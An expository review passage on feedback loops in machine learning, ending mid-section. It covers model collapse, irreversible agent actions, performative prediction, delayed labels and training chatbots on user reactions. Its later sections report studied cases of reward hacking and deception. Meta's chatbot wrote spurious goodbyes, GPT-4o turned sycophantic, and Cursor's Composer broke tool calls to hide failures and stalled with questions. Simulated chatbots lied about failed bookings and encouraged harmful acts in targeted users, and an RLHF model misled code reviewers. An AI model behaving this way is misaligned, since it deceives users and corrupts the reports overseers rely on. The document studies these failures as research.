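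### Models trained on their own output

A language model can write some of its own future training data, because people publish AI-written text online and developers collect text from the web to train later models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model learns from the output of the one before. Rare content disappears first, and later the output may vary little and barely resemble the original data. They call this model collapse.

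The main cause is chance. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and a model writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If that happens and the successor has no other data, it won't learn about the disease, and neither will models trained only on its output. Random errors can make common content more or less frequent, but they can't bring back a topic that has vanished.

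Variety shrinks for a related reason. Shumailov and colleagues consider repeatedly fitting a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous one. Each estimate of the variance is right on average, but errors in successive rounds multiply, and equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel. A 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original. They prove that the variance approaches zero with probability 1. Models that can't represent the data exactly, or that learn imperfectly, add further errors.

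In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, and trained the next generation on that dataset. When they kept none of the original text, later generations got worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. By the fifth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with text about something "translated into more than 100" languages. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text at each generation, performance fell only slightly.

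Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each generation of models wrote as many stories as the original set contained. The error on held-out stories rose from one generation to the next when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. Models still got worse, though more slowly, when the growing pool contained only generated stories, so the original data mattered as well as the quantity.

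Their mathematics for a simple linear model explains the difference. With replacement, each generation adds a new error of the same size, and the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, the newest batch is only 1/i of the pool at generation i, so it adds about 1/i² as much squared error. The sum

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow.

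This is a convincing reply to the claim that collapse is inevitable, but its standard for avoiding collapse is weak. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a series of models as avoiding collapse if its error stays bounded, even if the models perform worse than one trained on real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating too much synthetic data can make them worse in this way. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, a model that generated faces still got slowly worse with accumulation and seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories. The "real" children's stories in their language experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it tested whether models stay faithful to their first dataset rather than to human writing.

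In Hardt's theory, human text is the stable signal and generated text is the model's influence. If 90% of each new training set comes from the latest model and 10% is fresh human text, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by a tenth each round and halves in about seven. If developers instead keep all the text in one pool and add new text in the same proportions, the pool preserves good original data but also old errors. Halving the gap again would then take roughly 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed.

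These calculations assume that each model learns its training distribution perfectly, so they leave out the chance losses that Shumailov and colleagues consider the main cause of collapse. A model trained only on its own output stays the same in Hardt's theory, but it loses rare content if it learns from limited samples of that output.

Researchers now largely agree that training only on generated data is harmful and that enough real data can prevent collapse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes keeping real human data in the mix as the standard remedy. Researchers haven't settled how much real data is enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports evidence that small, fixed shares of real data don't stop it. Hardt's result that any fixed share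 of fresh human text is enough applies to models that learn perfectly from unlimited data, so it doesn't necessarily contradict these findings.

Developers also need to know how much of their data is real, but web text is seldom labelled. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier studies showed collapse in image, code and language models but gave developers no way to judge an unlabelled collection of text.

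## How do limits on the next state, and late measurements, affect a system?

The basic theory of retraining assumes that a given model always produces the same data, and it puts no limits on how the surroundings can change. In practice, banks don't let an agent take back a settled payment, companies require approval for some actions, and users carry habits from one version of a recommender to the next.

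A transition constraint limits which state can follow which. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, give a formal definition for agents that run as state machines, which are programs with an explicit list of states and moves. The legal moves form a set δ of triples:

δ ⊆ S × A × S

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. A triple (s, a, s') belongs to δ if action a can take the system from state s to state s', and P(s' | s, a) is zero for every triple outside δ. The same definition applies to any deployed system.

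Some limits on a system's next state come from the world. For example, a patient who has died cannot recover. Designers add other limits, such as approvals, rate limits and required checks. A system's history can also restrict what happens next, because people's response to a new version may depend on the versions they used before.

A state is absorbing if no permitted transition leaves it, as with death. A transition is irreversible if no series of permitted actions leads back to the earlier state. Sending a payment is irreversible, but the resulting state isn't absorbing because the recipient can return the money. Returning it creates a new state with two payments on record instead of restoring the earlier one.

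Irreversible mistakes add up. Suppose an agent gets 2% of its actions wrong. If it undoes each mistake straight away, there is rarely more than one to worry about. If the mistakes are permanent, the chance of at least one after 50 actions is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

A test that scored each action separately would give the agent 98% in both cases.

### A refund agent scored on closed tickets

Suppose a company scores a customer-service agent on how many tickets it closes. One hundred customers are waiting for refunds, and a rate limit allows the agent 240 actions a day. Handling a ticket properly takes three actions: issue the refund, confirm with the bank that it has settled, and close the ticket. But the software also lets the agent close a ticket immediately, after which it can't issue the refund.

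| Policy | Actions used | Tickets closed | Refunds settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close every ticket immediately | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Handle 70 properly and close 30 immediately | 240 | 100 | 70 |
| Handle as many as possible properly | 240 | 80 | 80 |

The top two policies both get a perfect score, although one pays 70 customers and the other pays nobody. If actions carry any penalty, the best policy is to close every ticket immediately. Training on this score would encourage reward hacking, which the next section discusses.

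Now suppose the designers remove every transition to "closed" except the one from "refund settled". Only the last of the three policies is still possible. The score drops from 100 to 80, while the number of refunds rises from 0 to 80. Every closed ticket now belongs to a customer who got their money, so the score no longer measures the same thing. A manager who compared only the scores would mistakenly think the agent had got worse.

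If some customers aren't owed a refund, the new rule lets the agent close their tickets only by paying them, so the score rewards it for doing so. The designers need to add another way to close a ticket, such as a refusal that a person has approved. Letting customers reopen tickets wouldn't be enough by itself, because if the company counts every closure, an agent that closes the same ticket twice gets two points.

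How the software checks that a refund has settled also matters. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves an engineering design and gets a success message, although the channel it was supposed to widen is still 1.5 mm wide. A payment tool can likewise report success before the bank has moved any money. If the rule accepts that message and one refund in ten later fails, 8 of every 80 closed tickets belong to customers who haven't been paid.

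### What an agent can undo

An agent may make a mistake, or its user may change their mind halfway through a task. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) divide the agent's state into two parts. The epistemic state is what the agent has in its context and believes, and software can always restore an earlier version by cutting back the context. The world state is what the agent has changed outside itself. Cutting back the context doesn't unsend an email, and an agent that has lost its record of the email may send it again.

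They sort actions by their effect on the world state. Some, such as reading a file, have no effect. A reversible action, such as creating a file, has an exact inverse. A compensable action has no inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable, as when an agent sends a correction after a mistaken email. An action is irreversible if compensation is impossible or impractical, as when an agent deletes the only copy of some data.

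Zhai and colleagues conclude that better planning can't remove the cost of undoing an action the agent has already taken. This is close to true by definition, but it suggests that designers should improve the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel a booking, or put irreversible steps as late as possible.

They also propose measuring a task by the share of its available tools that are harmless or reversible. This is a rough guide at best, because an agent might use its one irreversible tool constantly or never.

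In the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 used simulated tools to plan events, arrange travel and publish reports. Partway through each task, the user made a request that conflicted with something the model had already done. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new request | Quality | Earlier actions wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
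| Go back to the first conflicting action | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Know the request from the beginning | 3.79 | 0 |

Undoing work back to the first conflict worked about as well as restarting and wasted far less work. It helped most when the user narrowed the request, scoring 2.72, compared with 1.92 for continuing without undoing anything. When the user only added something, undoing earlier work made almost no difference. Even a full restart scored well below knowing the request from the beginning, which fits the idea that some actions can't be fully undone, such as sending a wrong email and then apologizing for it.

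### When a legal rollback is still wrong

Yang and colleagues show that an agent can follow every rule of its state machine and still recover badly. In their example, one part of a scheduling agent proposes meeting times and another sends the invitations. The first part then turns out to have used an outdated calendar. The state machine allows the agent to go back and propose new times, but people already have invitations to a time that may not be among them.

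The rule is based on too little of the state. The state, as defined here, includes everything that affects what can happen next, so it includes the invitations. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) take a similarly broad view in *Always-On Agents*, counting permissions and promises to outsiders as part of what a long-running agent must keep track of. They surveyed 435 works and found that researchers had concentrated more on storing and retrieving such information than on recovering from errors in it.

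Yang and colleagues built a system that checks whether later work depends on the output it is about to undo. If so, it blocks the rollback and reruns the whole task. They tested it on navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks in which the agent had already committed to some of its work. Restarting the failed part from its beginning never worked on these tasks. Their system succeeded in every case and typically repeated one or two actions, compared with 16 to 29 for a complete rerun.

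In a separate check of 47 recoveries, it allowed 35 and blocked 12. None of the 35 was unsafe, but even if they were a random sample, the true rate of unsafe recoveries could be as high as about 8%. The tests also covered only failures that the software could detect, such as a timeout, and people had to specify in advance where recovery was allowed.

An AI agent can recover badly from a crash and still produce a good final result. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, describe a document with an approved version and a newer one that failed a required check. After a crash, an agent might resume from the newer version and later repair it. The finished document would look fine, so an operator who judged only the result wouldn't learn that the agent restarts from rejected work.

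They also warn that retrying can duplicate an action. If the refund agent's payment request times out, the bank may already have processed it, so a second request could pay the customer twice.

### A registry of 536 tools

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) presents a registry that classifies agents' tools by how hard their effects are to undo. The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software.

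| Class | Meaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect on the outside world | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4 | Irreversible | 115 (21.5%) |

Of the 203 tools in the registry that change something, 57% are classed as irreversible, but Waghmare and Sufi prepared the labels with AI help and call them drafts. Sufi was the only reviewer and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. Of Sufi's 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 put the tool in a harder-to-reverse class and 6 in an easier one. Waghmare and Sufi say this match rate doesn't measure accuracy. The registry also counts tools, not how often agents use them.

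The experiments on undoing actions are more informative. In one, an agent made a mistake while editing a file, and a colleague then edited another paragraph. Restoring the saved original removed both the mistake and the colleague's work. Merging the versions instead preserved the colleague's paragraph. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added later. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that compared only the two states would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

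The same action can also be easy to undo in one environment and impossible to undo in another. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. "Close tab" therefore can't be permanently labeled reversible or irreversible, because reversibility depends on the state, the action and the next state together.

Waghmare and Sufi also estimated how often a rule based on these classes would interrupt an agent. They replayed recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and counted the points where the software would have asked a person for approval. The main version of the rule asked before any action in R2, R3 or R4, and became stricter about sending data out after the agent had read some data. The rule would have interrupted 651 of 770 harmless runs in which the agent had succeeded. People who get that many requests may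 start approving them without reading them, much as hospital staff may ignore an alert that is usually false.

### When earlier versions still matter

Borrowers may keep adapting to a bank's credit model long after the bank has replaced it. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore let the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model:

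d' = Tr(d; θ)

In stateful performativity, a fixed rule Tr gives the next distribution of data from the previous distribution d and the current model θ.

In their simplest example, d is a single number and each new model predicts the latest value. As an illustration, let d be the hours per week that a person spends on a video site:

next hours = 1 + ε × last hours + ε × prediction

The first ε is the strength of habit and the second is the influence of the model. Suppose ε is 0.6 and the person starts at 1 hour. Without the habit term, retraining gives 1.6, 1.96 and 2.18 hours, and the hours eventually settle at 2.5. With the habit term, it gives 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 hours, and the hours keep growing. Neither effect alone would make the hours grow without limit, but together they make each change 1.2 times the previous one.

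Brown and colleagues prove a general version of this. In the notation of the last section, retraining converges to a single stable result if

sensitivity × (1 + smoothness / strong convexity) < 1

In the example, habit lowers the limit on ε from 1 to 0.5. Another approach is to leave each model in place until the data settle, then retrain. In a simulation with credit records, this usually needed fewer retrainings but took longer overall.

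In the simulation, three groups with identical starting records learned about a new credit model at different speeds. Over the first ten rounds with ordinary retraining, the fastest group got 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest, but the gap later closed.

Memory also makes short tests misleading. Suppose a new version of an app would eventually raise the complaint rate from 10% to 20%, and each week the rate closes 30% of the remaining gap to its long-run level. The rate is 13% after one week and 17.6% after four. If the operator then brings back the old version, the rate falls to 15.3% the next week. An operator who compared the first week of each version would see 13% for the new one and 15.3% for the old one, and would mistakenly keep the new one.

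Farina and Perdomo have since extended their result on regret to data that depend on all earlier models in any way. The result compares models only on the data that appeared, so it doesn't rule out that another model would have led to better data. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* instead defines the best model as the one with the lowest loss after people have fully adapted to it. That is closer to what an operator wants to know, but it takes longer to measure.

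### Correcting a system with late labels

Suppose a team adjusts an alert threshold every week. Let x(t) be the threshold's error in week t, meaning how far it is above the right value. The team estimates the error and corrects a fraction k of it, but the labels are d weeks late. The error then follows this rule:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k · x(t−d)

To find out whether the error dies away, try solutions of the form x(t) = r^t. This gives

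r^(d+1) = r^d − k

The error disappears if every solution r, including complex ones, has an absolute value below 1. *Increasing delay as a strategy to prove stability* (AlSharawi and Cánovas, 2025) also uses this criterion, which is standard for such equations. With no delay, r = 1 − k, so the correction works for any k between 0 and 2.

With a delay of one week, the equation is r² − r + k = 0. Its two solutions multiply to k. Above k = 1/4 they are complex and have the same absolute value, √k, so the limit is k = 1. With a delay of two weeks, the limit is 0.618. The general condition is

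0 < k < 2 sin(90° / (2d + 1))

Suppose the threshold has been 10 points too high for some time. The table shows its error after each weekly adjustment.

| Week | No delay, k = 0.8 | One week late, k = 0.8 | Two weeks late, k = 0.8 | Two weeks late, k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −6 | −6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −7.6 | −14 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −15.6 | −1.1 |
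| 5 | 0.0 | 3.3 | −10.8 | −2.3 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0.4 | −2.6 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 12.9 | −2.3 |
| 8 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 21.5 | −1.6 |

Correcting 80% of the error works well when labels arrive promptly, but when they arrive two weeks late, it makes the threshold swing further and further. In week 6 the threshold is almost exactly right, but the team raises it by 12.5 points because the latest labels come from week 4, when it was 15.6 points too low. Every label is accurate, but each adjustment is made two weeks too late.

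A smaller correction is stable but slow. Outcomes such as graduation may take four years to observe, so a school system that adjusted its model every year would have to keep k below 0.35 to remain stable.

The team could also wait three weeks between adjustments, so that the labels it uses always come from the current threshold. With k = 0.8, the error is 2 after the first adjustment, 0.4 from week 4 and 0.08 from week 7. These results are much better than those in either column for labels two weeks late, but the team would take longer to react if the right threshold changed.

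Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, describe a system that uses waiting periods of this kind. The system decides how to respond to drift, meaning changes in a model's data or performance. After it retrains a model or returns to an old version, it can't repeat that action for a set time. They justify the wait on the grounds that retraining and approvals take time, but the calculation above gives another reason for it. The system also labels a random sample of recent cases and stops relying on the model when it can't show that the error rate is low enough. In tests with late labels, the system recovered quickly after drift and almost never broke its safety limit.

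A team can do better still if it keeps a record of its adjustments. If labels from two weeks ago show that the threshold was 10 points too high, and the team has lowered it by 8 since then, only 2 points remain to correct. Engineers call a more general form of this method a Smith predictor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) explains that it removes the delay from the feedback calculation if the model of the system is perfect, although the effects of each action still arrive late. For an alert threshold, the method depends on knowing what each adjustment does. If staff respond differently when alerts become more common, the right threshold may change too, and the team will have to wait for new labels to find out.

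## What do language models learn from the reactions they receive in use?

Chatbot operators seldom have to wait weeks for labels, because users react within minutes of a reply by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, adding a heart, rephrasing their request or leaving. Engineers call these logged reactions user signals. They are plentiful and free, and they come from the people who use the product. But they record users' immediate impressions, and people can like a reply that is wrong or bad for them. A model trained on user signals may therefore learn reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving what its designers meant the reward to measure.

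### How a heart becomes a reward

Meta's general chatbot, Meta AI, lets users press and hold a reply to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how they turned these hearts into a reward:

1. They chose a signal. Among new users, hearts went along with still being active in the second week, slightly more so than thumbs-up did.
2. They trained a reward model, a second language model that predicts the signal. It read a million replies with up to ten turns of conversation before each, labelled 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 otherwise.
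3. They trained the chatbot. It wrote four answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made answers like the best one more likely.

Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so the researchers added positive examples until hearts made up 10% of the training data. The reward model's scores are therefore far too high to read as probabilities, though the model can still rank replies. Replies without a heart counted as 0, though many users presumably liked a reply without reacting to it.

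The reward model's average score closely predicted the change in hearts from real users, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot. But nobody had yet trained those versions to earn hearts, and by Goodhart's law a measure can get worse once it becomes a target.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on annotators' judgements. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

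| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version sometimes answered message after message with a goodbye, even though the user was still typing.

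However, the goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. Per million replies, the aggressive version got about 280 more hearts than the baseline and wrote about 21,000 more replies with "bye". If replies with "bye" got hearts at twice the usual rate of one per 1,000, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 21 of the 280. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which is harder to classify as a hack or an improvement.

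The training had other drawbacks. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward model tended to give refusals lower scores, even when they were appropriate, and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues describe the gain in hearts as maintaining helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score. The moderate version seems to offer a much better trade-off.

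### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong in unusual detail.

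OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

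Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while two new signals each score the honest reply at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9. Training favours the reply with the higher weighted total.

| Weights | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 80% main reward, 20% one new signal | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 60% main reward, 20% each new signal | 0.68 | 0.72 |

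The honest reply still scores higher when either new signal is added alone, but the flattering reply scores higher when both are added, so a team that tested each signal separately would miss the change.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which the company gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the good results and the testers' impressions, and it relied on the results.

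Those A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed because they counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which the new reward was training the model to improve. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model does better both in training and in the test.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

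OpenAI then said it would treat problems like deception, hallucination and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the week of the rollback, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

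It is unclear how much of the problem came from the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said user feedback had likely amplified it, but did not report testing the same update without that reward.

Data from Anthropic, a rival company, make the explanation more plausible. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for signs that it could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. The topic may explain part of this, because these conversations are often about relationships and other personal matters, where people may give higher ratings anyway.

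The same study suggests that asking users about their long-term satisfaction would solve only part of the problem. Some people soon regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, making comments such as "it wasn't me". A later rating could catch these cases. Other users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, for example by ending a relationship, and most of them showed no regret, so they would presumably still give a good rating.

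### Meta's social chatbots

Meta also lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters. Meta deployed eight of the versions after the public launch in July 2024, the last in April 2025.

The team's stated goal was to increase engagement, which it measured in seven-day A/B tests. Engagement breadth is roughly the share of the test period in which the average user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all. A fair picture requires both measures, because depth can rise when light users leave. If half the users chat for 10 minutes and half for 30, depth is 20 minutes. If all the 10-minute users quit, depth rises to 30 minutes, although total use falls by a quarter.

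Seven of the eight versions raised engagement, by as much as 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the increase came from new features, such as letting users ask for images, which raised breadth by 1.7%.

Version 12 was the exception. Its breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and its depth fell by 2.9%, although it had looked like the best version so far on one of the team's own measures. For this measure, the team used its main reward model to compare each new version's replies with the old version's before release. The reward model had been trained on annotators' choices of the more engaging of two replies. A win rate of 50% means no difference, and successful versions usually got between 50% and 65%. Version 12 won 70.7% of the comparisons on user traffic but only 43.7% on traffic from the company's internal testing.

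Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. Emoji use had also risen sharply around this time. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two kinds of traffic, as a warning. This seems sensible, but the 65% limit is based on a single failure.

The reward model also went out of date quickly. A version trained on comparisons up to September 23, 2024, agreed with 60.8% of annotators' choices in what was then the latest batch of live chats. On the October 18 batch, it agreed with 50.3%, no better than chance. Adding that batch to the training data raised agreement to 64.4%. A likely reason for the decline is that each new chatbot version or feature changes the conversations the reward model scores.

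Besides the annotators' choices, the team had plenty of user signals. It built classifiers to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up, say, or send another message within ten minutes. It used these two to help pick training examples, but decided against using any of them as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues explain why:

- Users often ignore a clarifying question and rate only the final answer, so the classifier favours long answers over questions.
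- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. (This is also how Meta AI picked up its goodbyes.)
- The balance of positive and negative ratings differs between activities, such as romantic role play and making images. A classifier can do well by recognising the activity, without judging the reply.
- The classifier gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed before the latest reply.

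Correcting these errors would make the reward a better guide to engagement, which was the goal, but engagement doesn't show that users benefit. Sharma and colleagues found that some heavy users of Claude consulted it compulsively, over 40 to 300 or more exchanges, about matters as small as whether to shower or eat first. Similar use of Meta's characters would raise its engagement figures. To find out whether its characters are good for people, Meta would have to measure something else, such as loneliness, sleep or whether users are later glad they spent the time.

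A more direct sign of quality is that the share of replies that broke the instructions of a character's creator fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8. But version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the general model Meta built it from. That may not matter much in a chatbot for entertainment.

### A coding agent that changes every few hours

Cursor, a programming software company, trains its coding model, Composer, mostly in simulated sessions (Cursor Research Team, *Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026), but also on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from sessions with the current model, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. Engineers then test the new version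 and release it if it hasn't got significantly worse. Because the cycle is so short, nearly all the training data come from the model being adjusted, which makes over-optimisation less likely.

Composer reads files and runs commands by sending structured requests known as tool calls. At first, the engineers discarded any example with an invalid call, so those examples could never bring a negative reward. Composer soon learned to send invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Lenders and courts also lack outcomes for some of their cases, but here the model's learned behavior kept bad outcomes out of the data.

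In a hypothetical example, Composer gets 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. It completes 55 of the 100 tasks, so its recorded success rate is 55%. If it then breaks its tool call on every hard task, only the easy tasks remain in the records. Its recorded success rate rises to 90%, even though it completes only 45 tasks. The engineers fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

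Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function didn't discourage excessive questions, so the model made fewer and fewer edits. The engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

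It is difficult to get this balance right. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns c. If an edit has a probability p of being good, its expected reward is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The model does better by editing only if 2p − 1 is greater than c, which means

p > (1 + c) / 2

If c is 0, the model asks a question whenever its chance of success is below 50%. If c is −0.5, the cutoff is 25%. If c is −1, it never asks, even when it is very unlikely to succeed. The best value of c depends on how much a question would help, which varies by task. Meta's thumbs-up classifier undervalued questions.

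In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, live training made the model's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and response time by 10.3%. The gains are modest and reported without margins of error, but they come from people doing real work. They don't directly show that the code got better, since an edit can stay because nobody has noticed its bug.

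### Are real users hard to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores its data. But they argue that hacks are also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That is true by definition, but both of Composer's hacks arose because the reward didn't capture what users wanted.

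In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give reasons to doubt that users will expose the hacks. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to react badly when told of an error, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them, which it learned to do within a few rounds of training.

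Most people in therapy don't want this kind of encouragement, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and gave them harmful advice, while it treated nearly everyone else properly.

Training on user approval rewards a model for treating users differently. Suppose 98% of users approve only of sound advice and 2% approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98% approval, and one that gives everyone encouragement gets 2%. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it approves of gets 100%. Its operator would probably be pleased to see approval rise from 98% to 100%.

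The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy, but it improved the model's scores on public safety tests, which could give an operator false confidence. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original.

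The weakness of this work is its lack of real users. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble and instructed the simulated users how to react. They acknowledge that one setting, where harmful choices always turn out to be enjoyable, is unrealistic.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of training a model on people's judgements. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write and run their own tests, and were paid more for correct answers. The researchers had trained the model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, because this resembles how people check code in a hurry.

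After this training, the students approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Although nobody had set out to train it to mislead, the model had learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the students' own tests even when partly wrong.

The disagreement with Cursor seems to be mostly about timing. Users notice a broken tool call or a pointless question at once and can react before Cursor records the feedback, usually within an hour, but a subtle bug may take weeks to appear. Similarly, a traveller with a false confirmation may give a thumbs-up and discover the error at the airport. Even users who aren't gullible can give misleading feedback if they react before they know how things turned out.

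Cursor's experience shows that engineers can catch hacks that change a metric they monitor, such as the share of replies with edits, but not how many other hacks they missed. The simulations show that ordinary training can find a harmful strategy that works on very few people, if those people reward it. They don't measure how many real users reward such strategies, though the thumbs-up ratings in Anthropic's data suggest that some do.

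Cursor could settle much of this for its own product by taking random samples of edits from versions with and without live training, then having experts check them without a time limit or counting the bugs that appear over the next six months. If users are hard to fool, the version whose edits they keep more often should produce fewer bugs, including for beginners, who are least able to check the code. If beginners keep more edits but get just as many bugs, the model has learned to satisfy them without helping them. A test of chatbots would have to compare replies to similar questions from more and less vulnerable users, because an average over all users would hide the 2%.

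### Reward hacking without retraining

A model can also hack a reward within a single session, without any change to its parameters. This can happen when it revises its work several times and gets feedback on each draft. It reads this feedback before writing the next draft, so the drafts can drift towards whatever scores well.

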